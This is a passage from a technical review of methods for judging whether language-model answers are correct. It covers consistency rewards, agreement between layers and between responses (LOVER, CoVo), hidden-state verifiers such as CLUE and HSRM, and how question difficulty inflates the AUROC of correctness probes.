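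Making the bonus smaller doesn't help in such a group. Huang and colleagues give a stable wrong answer a reward of only 0.3, but if the other three responses get zero, its advantage is again +1.73 after dividing by the standard deviation. CORA does better because it applies $\beta$ after the division, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 cuts the advantage to about 0.87.

It can still be reasonable to reward consistency when the answer is wrong. Sometimes the reasoning is right and only the final choice is wrong, and penalising the mismatch could teach the model to follow its own argument. Rewarding consistency only on right answers also requires an answer key, which a consistency reward otherwise doesn't need. However, the model gets the same reward whether it changes the answer to fit the reasoning or the reasoning to fit the answer.

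Huang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared different bonuses for stable wrong answers. Accuracy on MMVU was 64.3% with no bonus, 65.6% with a bonus of 0.3, and 62.9% with a bonus of 0.5. They think a moderate bonus stabilises learning. The differences are small and come from one benchmark, so this is weak evidence that a small bonus for wrong answers helps and somewhat better evidence that it does no obvious harm.

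Lin and colleagues' results on the legal exam are more worrying. After ordinary training, 513 of 2,114 responses were consistent but wrong, compared with 840 after training with the consistency penalty. A check that accepted only consistent responses would have had a J of 0.19 on the first model and 0.05 on the second, whose reasoning supported its answer 96% of the time when the answer was right and 91% of the time when it was wrong. Harder training questions may have contributed, but the consistency penalty is the more likely cause, since it favors agreement whether or not the answer is right.

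## How can a model's internal representations be compared to judge an answer?

The verifiers described so far mostly judge the text of a response. Other methods compare the model's internal states while it writes. Researchers expect these states to agree more when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If so, these methods can judge an answer with few or no correctness labels.

The papers use "consistency" for several kinds of internal agreement, none of which means that the reasoning supports the answer. Majority voting is the natural baseline for all of them, since it also relies on agreement and needs no labels. A method that uses internal representations is worth the extra work only if it performs better than majority voting.

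### Layers within one response

The earliest of these methods compares a model's layers with each other. A language model normally predicts the next token from the hidden state at its last layer. A technique called the logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, did this at the answer token and measured how many of the earlier layers agreed with the last one:

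$$\text{internal consistency} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the answer decoded from layer $\ell$. If the first four layers of a five-layer model give false, true, true and true, and the last gives true, the score is 0.75.

The raw predictions needed a correction. On one dataset, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "true" a probability above 90% whatever the question was. Xie and colleagues therefore rebalanced each layer's predictions between true and false. (They had also balanced the datasets so that half the answers were true. The correction therefore relies on a little knowledge about the labels that most real problems wouldn't provide.)

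One of the paper's examples comes from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. The question gives a list of rules and asks whether Polly, who is a jompus, is amenable. In one response, Mistral-7B followed the rules to the right answer, "false", and internal consistency was 0.875. In another, it made up a rule that jompuses are impuses and wrongly concluded that Polly is amenable, and internal consistency was 0.656. A text-based consistency check would have accepted the second response because its answer follows from its reasoning. The lower score is encouraging, but the paper picked this example to illustrate the method, and it doesn't show how often wrong answers like this one score lower than right ones.

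The researchers also tested four models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families on four sets of true-or-false questions, sampling 40 responses per question and weighting each response's vote by its internal consistency. The paper reports improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points over a single response made by always taking the most likely token. The average gain over majority voting was smaller, at 0.6 to 1.7 points with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 0.1 to 1.2 points with a prompt that splits the question into smaller ones. Learning a separate weight for each layer from 500 held-out questions raised the gain over majority voting with ordinary prompting to between 1.5 and 2.3 points. Weights learned on PrOntoQA worked almost as well on the other datasets.

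The method assumes that a model is more likely to be right when it settles on its answer early. The method can help only if the model has some ability at the task. With ordinary prompting, Llama-2-7B scored 49.0% on PrOntoQA under majority voting, which is about chance, and weighting the votes did not change the score.

### Responses that share an answer

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, compare hidden states across separate responses instead of across layers. They group the responses by final answer and measure how similar the hidden states are within each group. They argue that if several responses reach the same answer from very different hidden states, the model's reasons for that answer may be inconsistent, and the answer is less likely to be right.

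The method takes one hidden state from each response, at a chosen layer, just before the model writes the letter of its answer. Each answer $a$ then gets a score:

$$V_a = \lambda \cdot \text{similarity}_a + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{frequency}_a$$

The frequency is the share of responses that give the answer. The similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses in the group. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

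Suppose three responses answer A and two answer B, with hidden states of only two numbers:

| Answer | Hidden states | Similarity | Frequency | Score at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.68 |

The three pairs in group A have similarities of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, while the only pair in group B has 0.96. Majority voting picks A, but this method picks B for any $\lambda$ above about 0.29. At $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to majority voting. At $\lambda = 1$ an answer that appears only once would always win, because there is no second response to differ from it.

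Jiang and colleagues also tried a sparse version, which first passes each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder. This network converts the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each nonzero number represents one recognisable concept.

They tested both versions on multiple-choice questions about common sense, medicine, exam subjects and how a passage continues, with 6 or 12 responses per question. They also ran a comparison that uses the same formula but replaces hidden-state similarity with an NLI model's judgement of whether the responses entail each other. The table shows accuracy for majority voting and the gain in points for the rest:

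| Model | Majority voting | NLI on the text | Raw hidden states | Sparse version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | +1.06 | +1.84 | +1.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.7% | +0.84 | +0.89 | +1.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.6% | +1.07 | +1.32 | +1.40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.3% | +0.55 | +0.76 | +0.89 |

The gains would be smaller across all questions, because the test covers only those on which the responses disagreed. If these were a third of all questions, a gain of 1.5 points would be half a point overall. Comparing the text alone achieves more than half of the best gain for every model. Some of the rest may come from better tie-breaking, since six responses can split three to three and the majority-voting baseline took the last answer in a tie. That would help explain why the gains were larger with six responses than with twelve, although Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because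 majority voting is weaker with fewer responses.

The method also relies on some labels, since Jiang and colleagues used half of the labelled questions to choose $\lambda$ and the layer. The average best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.29 to 0.73 across models.

They took questions on which two answers had nearly equal support and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 judge which group of responses reasoned more coherently. It picked the group with the higher sparse similarity in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. With raw hidden states the range was 45% to 73%, often no better than chance. Yet the sparse and raw versions improved accuracy by almost the same amount. Tracking coherence much more closely therefore added very little accuracy, which fits the weak link between consistency and correctness in the text-based results.

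### True and false versions of one claim

*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces LOVER, a method that trains a small network on a model's hidden states without labels showing which answers are correct. It extends the earlier CCS, a linear probe trained using the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS only works for yes-or-no questions, while LOVER handles questions with any number of possible answers.

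The language model first generates several responses to a question. LOVER makes two copies of each, adding "This is a true answer." to one and "This is a false answer." to the other. It runs both through the language model and takes the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer. A network with two hidden layers turns each hidden state into a probability that the added sentence is accurate: $p^+$ for the "true" copy and $p^-$ for the "false" copy. Training adjusts only this network, to satisfy three constraints:

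- **Negation.** Exactly one copy of each response should be accurate. The penalty is $(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$. The first part makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the network from giving both copies 0.5. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 cost 0.01 + 0.09.
- **Within a group.** Responses with the same final answer should get the same probabilities. For every pair of responses $i$ and $j$ in a group, the penalty is $(p_i^+ - p_j^+)^2 + (p_i^- - p_j^-)^2$.
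- **Between groups.** Exactly one of the distinct answers should be right. LOVER picks one response at random from each group and applies the penalty $(\sum_k p_k^+ - 1)^2$. Three answers with a probability of 1/3 each would satisfy this, so a second penalty, the entropy of the probabilities, favours concentrating them on one answer. It is 1.10 for three equal probabilities and 0.11 for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

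LOVER averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ for each response (0.75 in the first example), adds up these averages within each group, and chooses the answer whose group has the highest total.

None of LOVER's three constraints depends on which answer is true. A network that gave one wrong answer to each question a probability of 1 and the others 0 would satisfy all three perfectly. LOVER works only if truth is the easiest pattern for the network to find that fits exactly one answer per question. Another such pattern is being the answer the model favours, which would satisfy the constraints equally well.

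Even so, the results are the strongest of the methods that only select answers. Each cell gives accuracy in percent for majority voting, LOVER, and the same kind of network trained with correctness labels:

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 43.8 / 53.1 / 61.2 | 76.0 / 80.0 / 83.2 | 89.5 / 91.4 / 92.1 |
| iGSM (harder maths) | 34.5 / 41.3 / 44.5 | 39.0 / 42.5 / 43.8 | 51.0 / 52.0 / 54.3 |
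| HotpotQA (multi-hop facts) | 76.9 / 78.0 / 83.0 | 81.0 / 83.8 / 83.0 | 83.4 / 82.8 / 83.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam subjects) | 41.1 / 41.8 / 41.9 | 50.6 / 55.6 / 55.9 | 57.0 / 61.2 / 61.1 |

LOVER scores 3.3 points above majority voting on average and only 2 points below the version with labels. It scored below majority voting for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, although Wang and colleagues write that it had the highest accuracy in every scenario.

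The largest gain, about nine points on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, comes from a set-up in which the model does unusually badly. The model starts each response with a different first token, then always picks the most likely next token, and is not prompted to reason step by step. Mistral's single most likely response was right only 16% of the time. With ordinary random sampling, majority voting got 27.1% and LOVER got 31.3%, a gain of about four points.

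Much of LOVER's accuracy also comes from counting votes, because adding up probabilities within a group favours common answers. When Wang and colleagues used the highest probability in each group instead, average accuracy was 59.1%, slightly below the 60.3% for majority voting. So the network's scores are useful for adjusting a vote but don't seem good enough to replace one.

An ablation on Mistral-7B shows that the between-group constraint matters most when votes are added up. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.1% to 50.0%, and the network tended to give every "true" copy a probability near 1 and every "false" copy one near 0. It had learned to recognise the added sentence rather than judge whether the answer was right. Removing the within-group constraint lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues point out that this constraint is questionable because a response can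 reach the right answer through a mistake.

The between-group constraint also assumes that at least one response is right. To support this, Wang and colleagues report that ten samples from Qwen2.5 included a right answer on 91.43% of GSM8K questions. That figure can't describe the samples in the main results, because the network trained with labels chose a right answer 92.11% of the time there. The assumption is much less safe for hard questions and weak models.

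### Steps of the reasoning against candidate answers

The three methods above only choose between answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes CoVo, a method that uses internal agreement as a training reward. CoVo measures agreement through the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, so it doesn't compare hidden states directly.

CoVo samples 16 responses to a question and collects the distinct final answers. It then cuts each reasoning chain into steps. At each point $s_i$, starting with the question alone, it calculates how far the model is from each candidate answer $y$:

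$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j})$$

This is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens if the model had to answer immediately. The likelier the answer, the shorter the distance. The following toy chain has five points and one rival answer:

| Text so far | Distance to own answer | Distance to rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 1.2 | **1.0** |
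| After step 1 | **0.9** | 1.3 |
| After step 2 | 1.1 | **0.8** |
| After step 3 | **0.4** | 1.5 |
| After step 4 | **0.1** | 2.0 |

CoVo's "consistency" is the share of points where the chain's own answer is nearest, here 3/5, or 0.6. Its "volatility" is the position, counted from zero, of the last point where a rival is nearer, divided by the number of points, here 2/5, or 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues found that consistency averaged 0.82 for right responses and 0.24 for wrong ones on MMLU, a set of exam questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, volatility averaged 0.27 for right responses and 0.82 for wrong ones. But these averages pool different questions, and they don't show how well the scores separate right from wrong responses when the model's most common answer is wrong. A common answer is likely to be the nearest one from the beginning, so consistency may partly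 measure how common an answer is.

CoVo represents each response as a vector whose length is the response's consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It averages the vectors of all responses that share an answer, and each of those responses receives the length of the average vector as its reward.

Volatility matters much less in this formula than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Turning all the arrows by the same angle doesn't change the length of their average, so a group whose responses all have a volatility of 0.9 gets the same reward as if they all had 0.1, provided their consistency is the same. Volatility affects the reward only when it differs within the group. Because volatility lies between 0 and 1, these differences can lower the reward by at most about 12%, which keeps it close to the average consistency. The paper's proof that volatility lowers the reward assumes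 that a response strays further than others in its group.

CoVo adds a curiosity bonus for less predictable reasoning steps, to keep the responses varied. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on maths questions without using any answers. They compared the result with the reinforcement learning algorithm Reinforce++, using an answer key, and with TTRL, which rewards a response for matching the majority answer. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks in maths, science and common sense:

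| Model | Before training | Answer key | Majority answer | CoVo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 64.0% |

CoVo, which trains without any labels, did as well as training with them. But rewarding the majority answer did nearly as well, so there is little evidence that looking at intermediate steps helps. CoVo beat the majority reward by 0.3 to 0.6 points. For both Qwen models, more than half of that lead comes from AMC-23, a benchmark of 40 questions on which one more right answer raises the score by 2.5 points.

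### When every response makes the same mistake

All four methods assume that a model's mistakes are less orderly than its correct reasoning, but a mistake can be just as orderly. For example, suppose a coat costs £40 after a 20% discount, and a model is asked for the original price. The right answer is £50, since 80% of £50 is £40. A tempting mistake is to take 20% of £40, which is £8, and add it back to get £48.

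Suppose all 16 responses make this mistake:

| Method | What happens to £48 |
| --- | --- |
| Majority voting | It gets all 16 votes. |
| Agreement between layers | It wins whatever the weights are, and its scores are high if the layers settle on it early. |
| Similarity between responses | Its frequency is 1, and near-identical calculations probably give similar hidden states. |
| LOVER | With only one group, the between-group penalty becomes $(p^+ - 1)^2$, which trains the network to call the answer true. |
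| CoVo | There is no rival answer, so its consistency is 1 at every point. |

No method that chooses among the responses could get this question right, because none of them gives £50 as the answer. Treating the score as a sign that the answer is correct is a bigger problem, since most of these scores would be at or near their maximum. The published results mostly leave out this case. Jiang and colleagues tested only questions on which responses disagreed, and Zhang and colleagues concentrate on questions with more than one final answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when a model is confidently and systematically wrong.

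A few correct responses might not be enough for the correct answer to win. If 12 responses say £48 and 4 correctly say £50, £50 wins only if LOVER's average probability for it is more than three times as high as for £48. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the similarity within the £50 group has to exceed the similarity within the £48 group by more than 0.5. That is unlikely if the 12 mistaken responses all contain the same calculation.

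Zhang and colleagues address this worry. They prove, in a simplified setting, that rewarding the majority answer drives the model towards its most likely answer even when that answer is wrong. They suggest CoVo avoids this because wrong answers have low consistency and so may get no advantage in training. However, consistency only compares the candidates with each other. If the responses are split between £48 and £32, one of those two is the nearest answer at every point in the reasoning. If the model leans towards £48 throughout, responses ending in £48 get a consistency of 1 and those ending in £32 get 0, so training reinforces £48.

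Shared mistakes are common enough to matter. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that, for two models, a wrong answer outvoted the right one on 27% to 28% of problems. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that 60% of wrong answers to financial questions were highly stable when the question varied.

Newer models may also leave less room for improving on a vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat majority voting after a correction for the number of tests, and the weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time. The signals differed from those in the four methods above, but one result is relevant to CoVo. In Qwen3-8B, answers with a higher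 log-probability were more likely to be right when the model's reasoning mode was off, but less likely to be right when it was on. CoVo uses log-probabilities differently, comparing them between candidates, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on older models without such a mode.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on correctness labels could separate right answers from wrong ones, but probes trained to predict the model's uncertainty could not.

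## How well do classifiers on hidden states predict correctness?

Agreement between hidden states is an indirect sign that an answer is right. Researchers with correctness labels can instead train a classifier on the hidden states of right and wrong responses. These classifiers often score well, but much of their published accuracy seems to come from recognising hard questions rather than right answers.

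### CLUE: comparing a response with past successes and failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use a classifier so simple that it has no weights to train. It works on models that write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker:

1. Collect the model's responses to questions with known answers, and label each response right or wrong.
2. For each response, take the hidden states at the closing marker and subtract those at the opening marker, layer by layer.
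3. Average these changes over the right responses, and separately over the wrong ones. The two averages are the centroids.
4. For a new response, compute the change in the same way and measure its distance from each centroid.
5. Accept the response if it is closer to the success centroid.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance at each layer, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert a_\ell-b_\ell\rVert$$

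Here is a toy model with two layers and two numbers per hidden state:

| | Start | End | Change | Average success | Average failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) | (3, 4) | (0, 6) |

The change is 1 away from the average success at layer 1 and 2 away at layer 2, for an average distance of 1.5. Its distances from the average failure are 3 and 5, which average to 4. CLUE accepts the response because the change is closer to the average success.

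Liang and colleagues subtract the starting state to remove the prompt's influence, but this can't remove all of it, because a hard question also changes the reasoning that follows, for example by making it longer.

They built the centroids from 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong responses to maths problems, including problems from the American competition AIME up to 2023. They then tested CLUE on the 2024 and 2025 competitions, with 64 responses per problem. The comparison is with GPT-4o, which judged the part of each response after the reasoning. The J values below follow from the paper's error rates:

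| Responses | CLUE accuracy | CLUE J | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 80.9% | 0.60 | 58.6% | 0.17 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 85.2% | 0.69 | 59.2% | 0.19 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 81.1% | 0.41 | 80.1% | 0.47 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 77.7% | 0.51 | 73.0% | 0.20 |

CLUE is much better than GPT-4o on the smaller model's responses. It is less impressive on Polaris-4B's responses. That model gets 79.2% of its AIME 2024 responses right, so accepting every response would score nearly as well as CLUE, and GPT-4o has the higher J. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would be harder to beat.

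Choosing between responses is a better test, because all the candidates answer the same question. Liang and colleagues ranked the 64 responses by distance from the success centroid. They then either took the closest one or held a majority vote among the closest 16. Each cell gives accuracy in percent for an ordinary majority vote, the closest response, and the vote among the closest 16:

| | Nemotron-1.5B | Polaris-4B | DeepSeek-8B |
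| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 / 66.7 / 70.0 | 80.0 / 83.3 / 80.0 | 90.0 / 90.0 / 93.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 / 40.0 / 43.3 | 80.0 / 76.7 / 83.3 | 83.3 / 83.3 / 86.7 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 44.4 / 46.5 / 44.4 | 56.6 / 52.5 / 59.6 | 61.1 / 56.6 / 62.6 |

The vote among the closest 16 is never worse than an ordinary vote. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so Nemotron-1.5B's gain of 13.3 points is four problems. No other model gains more than one problem on either AIME. Taking the single closest response lowers accuracy in three of the nine cases. CLUE seems useful for removing bad responses before a vote, but less reliable for choosing a single response.

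The GPQA results show some transfer from maths to science, but the evidence on more varied questions is weaker. Liang and colleagues built new centroids for WebInstruct-verified, a set of questions on subjects such as law, finance and physics, and CLUE scored 60.4% on Nemotron-1.5B's responses and 59.2% on Polaris-4B's. They point out that GPT-4o did worse, at 54.0% and 48.1%. But the paper's counts of right and wrong responses imply that always predicting the more common label would score 68.4% and 56.1%.

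They also fed one model's responses through another model and ranked them with the second model's centroids. Using Nemotron-1.5B to rank DeepSeek-7B's responses to AIME 2024 raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.0%, a difference of one problem. They conclude that reinforcement learning separates right and wrong reasoning more cleanly than imitation does, but four models and differences this small can't establish that. The conference version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), words the main finding more cautiously. Its abstract refers to "measurable geometric differences", while the earlier abstract referred to "a geometrically separable signature".

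### HSRM: ranking candidates from their steps

CLUE reduces a whole response to one before-and-after difference in hidden states. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) keeps the intermediate steps and trains a small network to rank the candidates.

The method splits a response wherever punctuation and line breaks suggest the end of a step. It takes the last-layer hidden state just before each break, which gives one vector per step. A linear layer shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. A two-layer transformer encoder then processes the sequence, so the representation of each step can depend on the other steps. The network averages the encoder's outputs over the steps and converts the average into a single score.

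For training, Li and Zhu sample 64 responses to each question and compare every right response $i$ with every wrong response $j$ to the same question. Each pair adds a loss of

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores. If the right response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Questions where every response is right or every response is wrong add nothing. This is a good design for best-of-N, because the network gains nothing from learning which questions are hard.

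HSRM needs very little computation once the responses have been generated. It has 2 to 3.4 million parameters and takes at most 100 vectors per response, all of which the language model has already computed, whereas a text-based verifier has to process the whole response again. Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM needs about 100,000 times less computation per response than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. But HSRM requires access to the hidden states, which companies that sell a model through a text interface don't usually provide.

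The main comparison is with EORM, a text-based verifier with about 53 million parameters. With eight candidates per question, HSRM did at least as well as EORM in 15 of 16 combinations of Qwen3 model and maths benchmark. It roughly matched the 7-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K but fell behind it on harder problems, especially AIME. (HSRM had only 20 AIME problems to train on.)

A more revealing comparison uses signals that cost nothing, such as the length of the response or the probability the model gave its own words. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy of the best such signal in percent and the second is HSRM's:

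| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 83.2 / 85.6 | 92.2 / 92.6 | 94.3 / 95.0 | 95.4 / 95.8 |
| MATH-500 | 76.4 / 77.3 | 86.2 / 85.8 | 86.8 / 87.0 | 87.6 / 87.8 |
| AIME | 7.4 / 9.1 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 19.3 / 17.7 | 21.7 / 21.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0 / 41.6 | 49.2 / 50.1 | 51.4 / 53.0 | 52.5 / 53.1 |

HSRM's median advantage over the best training-free signal is half a point. The comparison is slightly unfair to HSRM because Li and Zhu picked the best signal for each cell after seeing the results, which nobody could do in practice. Still, the margin is small for a trained verifier. The baselines don't include majority voting, which also needs no training and usually works well.

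An ablation on GSM8K suggests that the hidden states matter more than the network trained on them. With Qwen3-1.7B, HSRM chose a right answer 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a similar-sized network trained on the text alone. Adding the text to the hidden states didn't help. The text may still contain the information, because the text network had to learn language from a few hundred maths questions, while the hidden states come from a model that had already learned it.

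HSRM transfers reasonably well to new questions. After training only on GSM8K or only on MATH-500, it beat EORM on OlympiadBench at all four model sizes. It doesn't transfer directly to new models. Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states have 2,048 numbers and Qwen3-14B's have 5,120, so a verifier trained on one can't take the other's as input. Li and Zhu trained a new verifier for each of three Llama models, and these beat EORM by 3.1 to 8.1 points. But with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, HSRM chose a right answer on only 56.8% of questions, although at least one of the eight candidates was right on 87.1%.

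### A probe can predict success before the model starts writing

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would pass the tests. On 444 tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.881.

Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the probe might only be measuring length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then subtracted what a linear fit on prompt length predicted for each number in the hidden state, and the probe still reached 0.842. So the hidden state contains more than prompt length, but the rest could still be task difficulty, which this control doesn't remove.

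A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt can't have any information about the quality of a particular attempt. If the model tried the same task ten times, that hidden state would be the same each time, and so would the probe's score. The probe can therefore have an AUROC of 0.881 without being able to choose between attempts at the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a neat example with two programming tasks. An AI agent tries each task ten times and solves one of them nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. There are 100 ways to pair a successful attempt with a failed one:

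- In 81 pairs, the success is on the easy task and the failure on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In one pair it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task. These are ties, which count as half.

The predictor's AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although it uses no information from the attempts themselves. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

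Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same question, which is 0.18 in the example. Many probe studies use one response per question, which makes $\lambda$ zero, so their AUROC doesn't measure whether a probe can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same question. If there are many questions, $\lambda$ stays close to zero even with several responses per question. In the agent datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, at least 99.93% of the pairs consisted of attempts by different models or at different tasks.

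### What remains when the question is the same

Bulut used public data to measure how well question difficulty alone predicts correctness. He scored each of 192,315 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same question. Most questions had only one other attempt. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes.

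He then reproduced a published result in which a probe predicts success from the first four tokens of a response. On 128 maths problems, his version scored 0.849 when he pooled the problems, close to the original 0.84. Twenty-two of the problems had enough right and wrong responses to compare attempts at the same problem, and on those the probe scored 0.496, which is chance. It stayed at chance at all ten points he tested, up to 512 tokens.

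He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found the same drop in four models using hidden states from about 15% of the way through a response. On GSM8K, they also cut responses off early, added "The answer is", and let the model finish the sentence 128 times. Very early in a response, almost none of these answers were right, yet a probe at the same point could already predict whether the full response would be correct. Since the model hadn't worked out the answer yet, the probe was probably using information about the question.

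Later in the response, there is more to find. The table compares AUROC across questions with AUROC within a question:

| Study | Task | Hidden states from | Across questions | Within a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulut | Maths problems | First 4 tokens | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| He and colleagues | GSM8K, average of 4 models | 15% of the way through | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| He and colleagues | MATH-500, average of 4 models | 15% of the way through | 0.66 | 0.51 |
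| He and colleagues | Logic puzzles, average of 4 models | 15% of the way through | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Li and Zhu | GSM8K, 4 models | Every step | Not reported | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Li and Zhu | MATH-500, 4 models | Every step | Not reported | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| He and colleagues, new method | Same 3 tasks and 4 models | Just before the conclusion | Not reported | 0.61 to 0.94 |

The last row shows PAIR, which He and colleagues designed to address this problem. It divides each response into phases by relative progress and trains a linear scorer for each phase, using only pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question. The final-phase scorer's within-question AUROC averages 0.80 across the twelve combinations of model and task. An ordinary probe on the hidden state just before the answer averages 0.72, so much of the improvement over early probes comes from using hidden states near the end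 of the response. PAIR also trained on 32 responses per question, compared with one for the ordinary probe. Some of the signal may also come from formatting, because He and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their script couldn't extract it.

HSRM also predicts correctness better when it uses only the end of a response. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode on, its within-question AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.67 when it used every step and 0.88 when it used only the part after the reasoning. Li and Zhu suggest that a hidden state in the middle of the reasoning may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects.

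Studies disagree somewhat on how well early hidden states predict correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that these states add little across questions once the baseline includes difficulty, but can still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Bulut also found a small signal (0.556 after 32 tokens) when he trained a new probe after removing each problem's average state. Most of the early signal came from three problems where failures were rare. In two of them, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning first.

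For AI agents, the early signal is even weaker. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. Within a task, the average AUROC over the first ten turns was 0.51 for both models. They estimate that stopping bad attempts early would save enough computation to be worthwhile only if the AUROC were about 0.84 to 0.93.

### Good confidence, poor selection

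In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They wanted the probe to be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 should be right. For Qwen3-14B on new TriviaQA questions, the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions that the probe had never trained on, the gaps were 0.014 and 0.529, and the probe's AUROC was 0.913.

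Yet choosing the answer the probe scored highest did about as well as majority voting. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. It would explain these results if the probe mainly detects whether the model knows the subject. If seven of ten answers to a question are right, giving all ten a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose among them.

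A score like this is still useful for telling a user how far to trust an answer, or for deciding which questions to attempt more times. It may work less well on models that reason for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict success before generation and found that the probes' AUROC fell as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning budget grew, even though the model's accuracy rose. Calibration also may not transfer. On MATH-500, Xi and colleagues' probe could still rank responses, but its scores no longer matched the success rates.

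### Controls that separate reasoning from shortcuts

All responses to a question should go together into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a classifier can memorise which training questions were hard and recognise them in the test data. The studies of HSRM and PAIR split their data this way. Di Cicco avoided the problem by using one attempt per task.

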